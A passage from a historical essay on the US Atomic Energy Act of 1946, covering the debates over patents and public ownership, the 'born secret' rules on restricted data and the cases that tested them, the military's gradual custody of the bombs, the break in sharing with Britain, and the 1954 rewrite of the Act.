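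The ban on private ownership of reactors explains why companies did not invest in atomic power before 1954 better than the patent rules do, since it would have kept electricity companies out under any patent law. Atomic Insights argues that the patent rules were the reason no company invested until Congress revised them that year. Those rules probably discouraged some firms, but Monsanto offered to spend its own money while they were still in force.

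### The argument over public ownership

The strongest argument for the monopoly was that a power pile also makes plutonium. Groves had told the senators this, and Durham repeated it in the House. If companies had owned piles, each would have had a stock of bomb material, and the government would have had to trust the companies' guards and their records of the material.

There was good reason for strict control, but it did not require the government to own everything. Congress could have let companies own reactors under licence, with inspectors on site and all the plutonium going to the Commission. The bill's supporters preferred government ownership in 1946 for practical reasons. An owner can recall material without first proving that the holder has committed a crime, and the Commission had no experience of inspecting private reactors. Truman had also argued in February that the benefits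 of atomic energy were "the heritage of the people" and that the country should distribute them as widely as possible.

Supporters also argued, as Millikin did in the conference, that the public had already paid for the technology. This argument was convincing for the wartime plants and inventions, but much weaker for inventions a company might later make with its own money, which section 11 also covered.

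Dewey Short, a Missouri Republican who led the minority's side of the House debate, complained that the bill gave a commission "the power of life and death over private industry". Jerry Voorhis, a California Democrat, asked whether assuring every business an equal opportunity to benefit from atomic energy destroyed private enterprise. "No, but–" Short began, and then called it "state socialism". He admitted in the same speech that he had never been so confused in his life and did not know how he would vote.

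Voorhis made the better case, but he was describing how section 7 might work one day. In 1947, every company that wanted to run a power reactor would have received equal treatment under that section because all would have been refused. Short was right about the extent of the Commission's power, though he could not say what he wanted instead.

Forest Harness, an Indiana Republican, made a more careful case, which concentrated on compulsory licensing. Ordinary patents, he said, reward inventors for disclosing their work, encourage investors to take risks, and lead competitors to look for a different way of doing the same thing. Under section 11, a competitor could instead wait for someone else to succeed and then demand a licence, having paid for none of the failed experiments. Harness added that witnesses at congressional hearings since 1912 had almost unanimously opposed compulsory licensing,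 partly because they thought it would favour large corporations over small ones. Those witnesses were mostly patent owners, inventors and manufacturers, so their agreement is not surprising.

Short also read a statement by John W. Anderson, a spokesman for small business, who predicted that the bill would create a black market in which foreign agents bought inventions for cash. A former assistant commissioner of patents told May's committee that the patent section had been copied from the Soviet constitution.

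Newman and Miller answered that Britain had used compulsory licensing since 1883. They also argued that an inventor of production or weapons equipment lost nothing of practical value, because the government was the only lawful customer and would pay an award. They responded to the charge of copying from the Soviet Union by noting that eleven senators had drafted the section and the Senate had adopted it unanimously. This response made the charge look silly but did not address the underlying complaint about state control.

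Newman and Miller only partly answered Harness's point about failed experiments. The Commission could consider an inventor's costs when it set a royalty, but it did not have to. They defended this by arguing that costs may bear no relation to an invention's worth, and that high royalties on an essential device would keep small manufacturers out. Both arguments are reasonable, but they would not have reassured an investor deciding whether to pay for ten years of research. Harness's objection mattered less in 1946 than it would have in an ordinary industry, because the government was paying for nearly all the research, but it would matter more as companies began to spend their own money.

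The House objected strongly to section 11. Newman and Miller point out that its substitute for the section did not mention secrecy, although the House voted for the death penalty for people who passed on secret data. Many conservatives, however, put security ahead of property. Mazuzan and Walker find it ironic that some of the monopoly's champions had fought big government throughout their careers.

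Fritz Lanham, a Texas Democrat who opposed compulsory licensing, asked whether, as a compromise, the whole Act should expire after three years, since new inventions would soon make it out of date. May replied that a senior naval officer had brought him an amendment to do that, but the Act passed without an expiry date. Opponents of the monopoly therefore had to persuade Congress to end it, whereas an expiry date would have forced Congress to defend it again in 1949, when companies knew more about reactors.

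In June 1950, soon after he left the Commission, Lilienthal called for the repeal of the 1946 Act. He wrote in *Collier's* magazine that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" than the atomic industry in America, and he blamed the Act for this.

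## Secret from birth: restricted data from 1946 to the present

The Commission owned all the plutonium in the country, whoever had made it, and section 10 of the Act applied a similar rule to knowledge. Restricted data were secret until the Commission released them, and the section did not limit them to information the government had paid for or even knew about. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Congress has never imposed such far-reaching controls on information about any other subject.

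### From "dissemination" to "control"

McMahon's draft of December 1945 had left basic science open and let the Commission control only technical information, in a section entitled "Dissemination of Information". This distinction did not survive the hearings. W. H. Davis, a witness in January 1946, said that in his experience basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". For example, a chemist who publishes the finding that a certain solvent takes up plutonium and leaves uranium behind also tells an engineer where to start in designing a separation plant. The draft also relied on the Espionage Act of 1917 to punish people who gave away technical information. The senators came to think that Act inadequate, and the spy news from Canada reinforced their worry.

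The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes how the senators revised the section on information in April. They retitled it "Control of Information", removed a declaration that free dissemination was its main principle, and made the development of atomic energy subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". They then replaced the two kinds of information with a single category, restricted data. One draft would also have let the Secretaries of War and the Navy write extra rules about military information.

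A single category had the practical advantage of requiring no immediate decisions. In the spring of 1946 nearly everything the Manhattan Project had learned was already secret, and a single category would keep it secret until someone released it. McMahon's first draft would have required someone to sort hundreds of thousands of documents into science and technique.

In their report on the bill, the senators conceded that secrecy would give only temporary protection, which would weaken day by day. Other nations would discover the same facts, because "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers". Some members of the House wanted much tighter controls. Their amendments would have barred the release of military information, required all five commissioners to agree before anything left the restricted category, and returned the whole project to the military for five years. Most of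 these failed on the floor or in the conference, but one motion to send the bill back to committee lost by only nine votes. By July the Senate's version, which had disappointed the scientists, was probably the most open one Congress would have passed.

### Three classes of data

Section 10 defines restricted data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons
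- the production of fissionable material
- the use of fissionable material in the production of power

It then subtracts any data that the Commission decides "may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

The third class was civilian, so the plans for a reactor to heat a town were restricted data, just as the plans for a bomb were. The definition left out uranium mining and the medical use of radioactive materials, but all three classes involved fission, so much of nuclear physics fell into at least one. In August 1948, after some prodding from its scientists, the Commission removed its restrictions on instruments, mathematics and most research in the physical and biological sciences. It kept them on weapons, the fission process and the properties of elements with atomic numbers above 90. Those elements include uranium (92) and plutonium (94), so open work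 on either was still effectively impossible.

The definition also had no exception for facts already published. Jerome Luntz, editor of the magazine *Nucleonics*, raised this problem with the Joint Committee in 1954. He asked what would happen to his magazine if the Commission had told it that the fabrication of reactor fuel was a secret subject, and it then printed an unsolicited article about it from abroad.

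Restricted data stays secret unless officials release it. Executive orders govern most other American secrets, and under them information stays open unless an official with the proper authority decides that it meets the test for secrecy. Officials must therefore decide whether to classify a radar design and, later, whether to release it. Congress made the first decision for reactor designs in 1946, so officials decide only whether a design fits the definition of restricted data and whether to release it.

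Unlike Section 10, the executive orders have also mostly exempted private work. President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no government secrets, unless the government acquired a property interest in it.

Congress left some of McMahon's original purpose in the Act. Section 10 directed the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs, and section 3 barred it from adding secrecy terms to research contracts beyond those the law required. But Congress set no deadline for releasing information, and the test for release, read literally, ruled out publishing anything that might do the slightest harm to security, however useful it was. In 1954 Congress changed the test to "undue risk", which let officials weigh the harm against the benefit.

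### Penalties, clearances and injunctions

The punishment for mishandling restricted data depended mainly on what the offender intended or had reason to believe.

| Section | Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(b)(2)(A) | Communicating restricted data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 20 years and $20,000; death or life imprisonment if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it |
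| 10(b)(2)(B) | Communicating restricted data to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either of those ends | 10 years and $10,000 |
| 10(b)(3) | Acquiring restricted data | Same intent as in 10(b)(2)(A) | Same as in 10(b)(2)(A) |
| 10(b)(4) | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying restricted data used in government-supported work | Same intent as in 10(b)(2)(A) | Same as in 10(b)(2)(A) |
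| 16(b) | Breaking most of the Act's other rules, including the duty to report inventions | Wilfulness | 2 years and $5,000, or 20 years and $20,000 with the same intent as in 10(b)(2)(A) |

These requirements protected people who talked innocently. An engineer who described a secret process to a colleague, with no reason to think it would go further, committed no crime under section 10. A prosecution could begin only at the express direction of the Attorney General, who first had to advise the Commission about it.

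The second offence in the table was still very broad, because it covered an advantage to any foreign nation, friendly or hostile. Scientists publish so that other scientists, including some abroad, can use their results. Almost anyone who printed useful restricted data in a journal therefore had reason to believe that a foreign nation would gain from it.

Section 10 also gave the FBI a role in deciding who could see restricted data. Before the Commission could sign a contract for research or production, or issue a licence for production equipment or for the use of atomic energy, the other party had to agree in writing not to give anyone access to restricted data until the FBI had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had decided that access would not endanger security. Except in an emergency, the Commission could not hire anyone until the FBI had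 investigated them. People whom the Manhattan District had trusted could continue working while the FBI got through the backlog.

According to a 1980 *George Washington Law Review* article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, these clearance rules began as amendments on the House floor and so received little study. They applied only to the Commission's staff and to people who dealt with it through contracts, research arrangements or licences, and people without such a connection had not agreed to anything.

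Section 16(c) allowed the Commission to seek a court injunction against anyone it judged was about to violate any provision of the Act, to block the violation in advance. An injunction against an author or a magazine would be a prior restraint, a court order that stops publication before it happens. American judges have long treated prior restraints as the most suspect kind of limit on the press. The Commission did not have to convince a jury or wait until the information was out.

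### A chemist in 1947

Suppose that in 1947 a chemist with a private laboratory discovers a reaction in which one uranium compound takes up slightly more uranium-235 than another. Repeating the reaction many times enriches the uranium. The chemist has never worked for the government, and everything in the notebook comes from published chemistry and private experiments.

On a literal reading of the 1946 Act, a chemist who discovered a way to separate uranium-235 had created restricted data, because separation counted as producing fissionable material. Making the discovery was legal. The Act exempted small-scale research from most licences, and acquiring restricted data was a crime only for someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The chemist needed no FBI clearance either. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that people could create restricted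 data and then lose the right to possess them because they lacked a clearance, but the 1946 text did not go that far. It let the Commission claim the chemist's enriched uranium, but it contained no general ban on keeping notes on the work.

The chemist had to report the method to the Commission under section 11 or describe it in a patent application, which the Patent Office would have to show the Commission. The chemist had sixty days to do so after completing the invention or first having reason to believe that it was useful for this purpose, whichever came later. A chemist who wilfully kept quiet risked two years in prison.

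The law is much less clear about what the chemist may say. Explaining the method to a trusted laboratory assistant is probably legal, because the chemist has no reason to expect harm from it. Publishing it in a chemistry journal is probably illegal, because foreign governments read such journals and a cheaper way of enriching uranium would plainly give them an advantage. The chemist could face ten years in prison. A chemist who honestly thought the method too slow to be useful would have a defence, but a jury would judge that belief later, perhaps after someone else had made the method work.

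Asking the Commission would be safest, but it could not easily answer. Objecting to one paragraph would reveal to a person without a clearance which of the chemist's ideas were correct.

### Did Congress mean to cover private discoveries?

The example assumes that section 10 applies to a private chemist. The Act does not contain the phrases "born secret" or "born classified", which came later. James Newman, who had helped to draft the Act, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1947 that the section covered private discoveries. Restricted data were "all data" on the three subjects, so he reasoned that it made no difference whether a scientist found them in a government laboratory or through independent research. Newman knew the text as well as anyone and did not admire this part of it. But he was giving his own view after the vote, and House members who had never discussed the question with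 him had also voted for the bill.

The government's lawyers were less certain. In July 1947 the Attorney General, Tom Clark, wrote to the Commission about "the problem of censorship of 'off-project' development". He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying the section to private work was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested that Congress remove the doubt by adding a phrase such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission sent his letter to the Joint Committee, which did nothing about it.

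Richard Hewlett, the Commission's official historian, gives this account in an essay printed with the 1980 House report. *News and Notes*, a post on Alex Wellerstein's blog, calls Hewlett's histories extremely useful but notes that he could not always cite his sources precisely because many were secret. This essay does give the dates of the letters. Hewlett concludes that the Commission adopted "born classified" as a working assumption without ever using the term. At first this caused the Commission few problems, because nearly all atomic research took place in its own laboratories or under its contracts, and almost nobody outside was producing restricted data.

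Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, considers the law vague on whether it covers private information. The *George Washington Law Review* article goes further, arguing that if Congress intended to control private information, it did so in a "highly ambiguous, equivocal, and uncertain way". The hearings, reports and debates hardly mention the subject. When members of Congress discussed restricted data, they seemed to assume that the government already had the data. The article adds that the reporting and patent rules arguably already gave the government control over important private discoveries.

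That last argument can also support the other side, because Congress required private inventors to report their work within sixty days and so had plainly thought about people like the chemist. It would have been odd to demand a confidential report from them and then let them publish. The wording of section 10 fits Newman's reading best, but there is little sign that Congress considered what that reading would mean for a scientist with no ties to the government.

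The Joint Committee was still unsure about automatic classification when it was rewriting the Act in 1954. Carl Durham asked whether a physicist who had never dealt with the Commission or seen a secret document could write a newspaper article that counted as classified. He said it looked possible to him, and "that is the point that worries me". For a time the committee favoured a draft under which nothing became restricted data until the Commission decided it should. J. Lee Rankin, an Assistant Attorney General, objected that prosecutors in spy cases would then have to prove that the Commission had classified the information properly, and might have to show the court its classification guides, some of which were themselves secret. The committee returned to the automatic rule of 1946 to avoid hampering spy prosecutions, leaving Durham's question unanswered.

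### Authors and companies that complied

The first dispute over private information began before the Act had passed. In the autumn of 1945 nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, led by the physicist William Stephens, tried to figure out how the bomb worked. They had spent the war on radar and had no duty of secrecy to the Manhattan Project. Using pre-war papers and the Smyth report, they gave seminars and turned the notes into a book. They wanted to show that any competent physicist could do the same.

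One chapter described "a spherically symmetrical implosion", in which pressure from all sides squeezes the core of a bomb until it explodes. The first test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb had worked this way, and within the project even the word "implosion" was taboo. When the publisher's reviewers raised doubts about the manuscript, the authors denounced censorship at a press conference but agreed to show it to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, strongly advised the department to say only that the book was not based on project work. He saw that asking for precise cuts would confirm which parts were true.

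Groves wanted the passage removed. An officer from his declassification staff alleged that the authors had seen secret reports. Stephens answered that their figure for plutonium production came from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr in the *New York Times*, and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. The authors cut the passage in return for a letter approving publication.

The new Commission took over the case in January 1947, and the Act made it harder to settle. William Parsons, the officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, read the old draft and feared that the commissioners might be liable if they let it appear. If the passage was restricted data, somebody also had to recover the thirty or forty copies that the authors had already sent out, and the publisher had lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens rewrite the list from memory. Stephens was reluctant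 until he knew what would happen to the people on it. The book finally came out in late 1948, without the passage, and attracted almost no notice. That year a former student who had worked on the book had to defend his part in the project at a security clearance hearing.

The Pennsylvania scientists had consented to a review, so nobody found out whether the government could have stopped them. Later cases followed a similar pattern. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. Because Bethe had worked inside the project, his article was a weaker test of the government's power over private information than the Pennsylvania book.

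Private companies raised the question again in 1960, when several wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium-235 by spinning uranium in the form of a gas. Firms in Western Europe were already working on it, so the Commission could not simply refuse the American companies. But centrifuges might let a country enrich uranium cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. The Commission already had a permit system under which companies could see some of its restricted data if they followed its security rules. In April 1961 it extended the system to all private centrifuge work, "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired", so even companies that did not want the Commission's data had to follow its rules.

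The Commission's staff knew that the legal basis was uncertain. In 1964 they considered forbidding private people to share or receive any restricted data about centrifuges, but rejected the idea because it would have raised "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without due process or payment. A draft regulation that year openly stated for the first time the Commission's position that the definition of restricted data covered information from anyone, including people who had never taken part in government atomic work. The Commission showed the draft to an industry association before opening it to public comment. The association worried mainly about losing trade secrets to competitors and did not press the constitutional issue.

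One of the Commission's lawyers, Franklin Parks, did consider free speech in 1965. He thought the rules were a reasonable exercise of sovereign power and cited *Schenck v. United States*, a 1919 decision that upheld a man's conviction for distributing leaflets against the draft. The decision was already much criticised, and in 1969 the Supreme Court adopted a much stricter test for punishing political speech. But by then the Commission had asked four companies with permits to stop their private centrifuge research, and all four had complied.

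### *United States v. Progressive*

No author refused the government until 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer opposed to nuclear weapons, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, he said that all his information came from unclassified sources, and the editors argued that readers needed it to understand the debate over nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's powers over information, replied that the article contained restricted data and would help other countries build the bomb. It offered to rewrite the article, but the magazine refused.

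On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication. Courts had done the same in 1971, when they stopped the *New York Times* for about two weeks from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, until the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. *The H-Bomb Case* mistakenly calls the 1979 order the first time that the US government had censored a publication on national security grounds. But the government's argument in 1979 was new. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to show that any official had classified the information, or that anyone had leaked or stolen it. It only had to show that the article fit the definition of restricted data and that the magazine would publish it with the knowledge that the Act required.

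Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. According to the Free Speech Center, he recognised that wrongly ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate it.

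Warren's reasoning depended much more on the size of the possible disaster than on how likely the article was to cause it. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would also have needed a working fission bomb to set it off, fissionable material and a large weapons programme, none of which it could get from a magazine. His point about public debate did not fully answer the editors, who wanted to show that the secret was not well kept and could hardly do that without printing it. His better argument was that nobody could reverse the publication of a real weapon design, whereas a court could lift a mistaken injunction.

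The injunction also helped the magazine prove its point. By going to court, the government confirmed that Morland's article was at least partly right, as Bradbury had warned in 1946 that such action would. Others then published essentially the same information, and the government dropped its case. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days. Wellerstein writes that the appeal judges were skeptical that work drawn from readily available information could be secret, and that the case exposed the "shaky legal foundations" of restricted data. But the judges never ruled, so the question remained open. Wellerstein doubts that the Pennsylvania physicists would have fared as well if they had refused to cooperate in 1946.

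### SILEX and the unanswered question

After the *Progressive* case, the Department of Energy became more cautious about private information but still claimed the power to control it. Under its 1998 regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that privately generated information is restricted data, and must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used this power on 26 June 2001, for information about a method called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX).

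The regulation moves restricted data somewhat closer to ordinary classification. The Act still makes the information secret from the moment it exists, but in practice a private inventor can now expect a senior official to make a decision. A rule on isotope separation had already relaxed the law for people like the chemist of 1947. Under procedures dating from the late 1960s and early 1970s, researchers may work openly on new separation methods until one shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of fissionable material. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokingly describes such information as becoming classified only in "adolescence". The rule gives researchers more freedom at the start, but they must judge for themselves when their work has reached the point at which it becomes secret.

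No court has finally decided whether Congress can make private speech secret in this way. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. The government's best argument is that section 10 restricts technical information about an exceptionally dangerous subject, leaves people free to criticise nuclear policy, and punishes only those who intend harm or have reason to expect it. That argument is strong for a working bomb design but much weaker for other information that "all data" covers, such as a reactor design or facts that a foreign journal has already printed. Authors also cannot reliably predict what the government will object to, so they may avoid the whole subject. Luntz told the Joint Committee in 1954 that many reporters already did.

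American courts decide only live disputes between parties, and the disputes over restricted data have kept ending early. The Pennsylvania scientists, *Scientific American* and the centrifuge companies all gave way, so none of them had a case to bring. In 1979 the government dropped its case. Warren had upheld the law in a preliminary order, but such an order from a trial judge does not bind other courts. *Born secret*, an encyclopedia article, still described the rule's constitutionality as untested in American courts in its March 2026 version.

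## The law in use and its revision, 1947–1977

The Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and bombs on 1 January 1947, under an executive order Truman had signed the day before. Nearly 2,000 soldiers, about 4,000 government employees and some 38,000 contractors' workers came with them. Over the next thirty years the armed forces got the bombs back, private companies got reactors, and Congress abolished both the Commission and the Joint Committee.

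### The fight over Lilienthal

Truman had picked five commissioners by the end of October 1946. The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. He had also helped to write the first American plan for international control of the atom. The others were Sumner Pike, a businessman; Lewis Strauss, a financier; William Waymack, a newspaper editor; and Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos. Mazuzan and Walker note that four of the five were registered Republicans and that Lilienthal belonged to no party.

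Their confirmation was still difficult. The Republicans had just won control of Congress, and the Joint Committee's nine senators held hearings on the nominees from late January to early March 1947. Kenneth McKellar, a Tennessee Democrat who had quarrelled with Lilienthal for years over jobs at the TVA, came to the hearings and suggested that Lilienthal was a communist sympathiser. Robert Taft, one of the most powerful Republicans in the Senate, also opposed him. Vandenberg, whose first liaison amendment had alarmed the scientists a year earlier, spoke in his favour. The Senate confirmed Lilienthal on 9 April by 50 votes to 31.

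For its first three months, the Commission ran the country's atomic programme without knowing whether its chairman, Lilienthal, would keep his job. Senate confirmation was one of the Act's main checks on the Commission, but when senators first used it, they focused more on the TVA and Lilienthal's loyalty than on how he would manage a monopoly over plutonium.

### A civilian agency that made weapons

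On 3 April 1947 Lilienthal went to the White House to tell Truman how many atomic bombs the country had. The commissioners had left the number blank in their written report. Lilienthal gave it aloud, and Truman was shocked. The number was about thirteen, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study. None of the bombs was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them.

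The stockpile grew to just over 800 weapons by the middle of 1952 and more than 12,000 by the middle of 1959. At first its size depended on what the Commission's plants could make. From May 1949 the Military Liaison Committee sent the Commission requirements based on war plans. Lilienthal thought the requirements arbitrary, but the commissioners had no war plans of their own with which to challenge them, and the Secretary of Defense did not want them involved in military planning. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the Army alone needed 151,000 weapons. He estimated that one field army might fire 423 atomic warheads in a day of intense combat, not counting its anti-aircraft missiles.

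*Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history for 1947 to 1952, has as its main theme the Commission's shift from hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy to the "grim realization" that weapons had to come first. Scarce uranium contributed to this shift, because any uranium used in an experimental power reactor was unavailable for bombs. Even so, by the end of 1952 the Commission had a dozen experimental or research reactors and was paying hundreds of nuclear scientists to work in their own laboratories.

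The hardest test of civilian judgement came after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal and two other commissioners agreed, and two disagreed. McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, and the Defense Department lobbied hard for the bomb. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue.

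The military strongly influenced the commissioners, as Wendell Furry had predicted, but the liaison committee he worried about was probably a minor reason. The Berlin blockade, the Soviet test and the Korean War made elected civilians want more bombs, and the senator most closely associated with civilian control wanted the most powerful type. The Act had settled who would run the programme but could not make them prefer power stations. An Army-run agency would probably have built much the same arsenal.

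### How the armed forces got custody of the bombs

Within a year, the armed forces began asking for the finished weapons. Section 6 of the Act allowed the President to order the Commission to hand them over. General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the liaison committee, wrote to Lilienthal in November 1947 that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs unless they held them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and that the inspections that kept them reliable also showed his staff how to improve them.

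In 1948 Kenneth Nichols, who now headed the services' joint organisation for atomic weapons, wrote a memorandum arguing for military custody of the weapons. He said that divided responsibility left "room for failure to act" in an emergency, and that crews needed to know their weapons thoroughly before they used them. James Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, took the request to Truman on 21 July. The Soviet blockade of Berlin was a month old, and Truman had sent bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States.

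Truman refused, announcing on 24 July that he regarded custody as "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal, he also cited the link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world.

Soldiers were already doing most of the work under the Commission's supervision. One storage site, code-named Baker, had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and repaired the bombs. By 1950 Bradbury's objection that they lacked the skill no longer held. Custody then moved in stages, each by a President's decision under section 6 or its successor:

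| Date | What the President approved |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Ninety bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores, for training |
| Summer 1950 | Similar assemblies for Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier; the cores stayed in the United States under the Commission |
| April 1951 | A small number of nuclear cores, sent to Guam in Air Force custody |
| September 1952 | In principle, Defense Department custody of all weapons overseas, and of as many at home as readiness required |
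| June 1953 | Cores to match the assemblies already at sea or at bases where the United States needed nobody's permission |
| August 1955 | Wider transfers, with the Commission keeping weapons above 600 kilotons, about forty times the Hiroshima bomb |
| February 1959 | The larger weapons too, once they had left the central stockpile for military bases |
| February 1967 | All finished weapons still with the Commission |

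Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, found out about the 1951 request indirectly and telephoned the White House. By the time Truman saw him, the decision had been made. According to a Commission account attached to a White House aide's 1961 memo, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, Dean considered the decision the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve. By the same account, the transfers planned for 1960 and 1961 left the Commission with less than a tenth of the stockpile.

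Even the Commission's custody of its remaining weapons had weakened. From June 1956 military officers could act as its custodians. Under an agreement of the same year, every weapon the Commission still held would pass automatically to the services if a single senior commander declared a defence emergency, though the transfer would not have given the commander authority to use the weapons. A 1960 change to the agreement allowed only the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them to order the transfer.

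The practical case for civilian custody weakened as weapons changed. A warhead mounted on a missile in a silo could not be kept in civilian storage, and by the 1960s commanders expected minutes of warning instead of hours. The decision to use a weapon belonged to the President throughout. But while the Commission held the bombs, officers physically could not use them without a civilian's cooperation. Overseas bases lost that protection years before anything comparable replaced it.

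### The breach with Britain

The 1946 ban on exchanging atomic information conflicted with wartime promises that Congress had not seen. Under the Quebec agreement, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb or to give anyone else information about it. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a second paper promising full collaboration after the defeat of Japan. Truman also signed a short statement in November 1945 that he wanted "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada.

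The Joint Committee learned of the Quebec agreement in May 1947, when Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, described it in closed session. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were furious that a foreign government had a veto over the American bomb. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada reached a new understanding without a treaty or a vote in Congress. Britain gave up the veto and let the United States have most of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, and the Americans agreed to share information in nine limited fields.

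The American and British governments soon disagreed over what their understanding covered, particularly once it was known that Britain planned to produce its own plutonium. Talks on a fuller partnership collapsed in early 1950, after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team at Los Alamos who had given the Soviet Union detailed information on the plutonium bomb.

Churchill later told the House of Commons that McMahon had said there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known of the Quebec agreement. The remark was polite but too strong, since the senators had many other reasons to pass a law. It is more plausible if applied only to the Act's ban on sharing information. The House had removed the Senate's promise of eventual sharing by only five votes, and a few members might have voted differently if they had known they were breaking an American commitment.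 But the senators' anger in 1947 suggests that some would have wanted to break it.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) first eased the Act's limits on sharing information with other countries. It let the Commission share restricted data on processing uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but nothing on the design or manufacture of weapons. The receiving country's security had to be adequate, and the commissioners had to agree unanimously that the exchange would substantially promote American security and would not endanger it. The National Security Council had to make a written recommendation, and the President a written finding. The Joint Committee then had to have full information for thirty days while Congress was in session.

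That last condition excluded what the British needed most. They had decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and they tested it in October 1952. Losing American help made the British program slower and more expensive, but it did not limit the number of nuclear powers. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own. In practice this meant Britain, which qualified because of the weapons it had developed without American help.

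### What Congress rewrote in 1954

By 1953 the government's monopoly over reactors had lost some of its supporters. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (1986), by the Energy Department historians Holl, Anders and Buck, gives three reasons: naval reactors had shown that nuclear power could work, companies were interested, and President Dwight Eisenhower saw American nuclear expertise as a "wasting asset" that would lose its value as other countries caught up. In December 1953 he proposed to the United Nations an international pool of fissionable material for peaceful use. The 1946 Act was an obstacle to both private reactors and cooperation with other countries.

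The Joint Committee wrote a new statute, and the debate over it revived an old quarrel about public and private electricity. The Commission was about to sign the Dixon–Yates contract, under which two private utilities would build a coal-fired plant at West Memphis, Arkansas, to replace electricity that the TVA was supplying to the Commission. Democrats suspected a scheme to weaken the TVA, and three commissioners had opposed the contract before Eisenhower ordered it. Opponents of the atomic bill also argued, much as Millikin had in 1946, that it would give companies technology the public had paid for. Their filibuster was one of the longest in Senate history.

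A dispute over patents caused the last delay. The committee's bill required owners of atomic power patents to license them to competitors for five years, and the Senate extended this to ten. The conference committee kept the requirement only for firms that chose to share their own inventions. The Senate rejected this change on 13 August, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954) reported three days later. The final law returned to the five-year period, and Eisenhower signed it on 30 August.

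The main changes were these:

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Commission owns them if they make fissionable material | Companies may own and run them under licence |
| Fissionable material, renamed "special nuclear material" | Government owns it | Government still owns it and leases it to licensees |
| New civilian uses | Report to Congress, then a wait of ninety days in session | No report or wait; the Commission must find that a type of reactor has practical value before issuing commercial licences |
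| Patents | None on producing fissionable material or on weapons | Banned only for weapons; compulsory licensing for five years |
| Foreign cooperation | Banned, with narrow exceptions from 1951 | Allowed under formal agreements, after thirty days before the Joint Committee |
| Releasing restricted data | Only if publication would not harm security | If publication poses no "undue risk", with continuous review |

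The imaginary power company of 1947 could now have built its station. It would have needed a construction permit, then an operating licence, and a licence for each person who worked the controls. It would have rented its uranium from the government and sold its plutonium to the government. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964.

The requirement to find "practical value" had the same weakness as the report-and-wait rule, and the Commission never made the finding. Until Congress dropped the requirement in 1970, the Commission licensed even large power stations as research and development, so their owners avoided the antitrust review that came with a commercial licence.

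Companies still moved slowly after the ban on private reactors ended, because cost held them back. The Commission offered them free use of its laboratories, loans of fuel and help with research costs, and it received four proposals in the first round. In two of these, the applicants wanted the government to own the project and let them take part.

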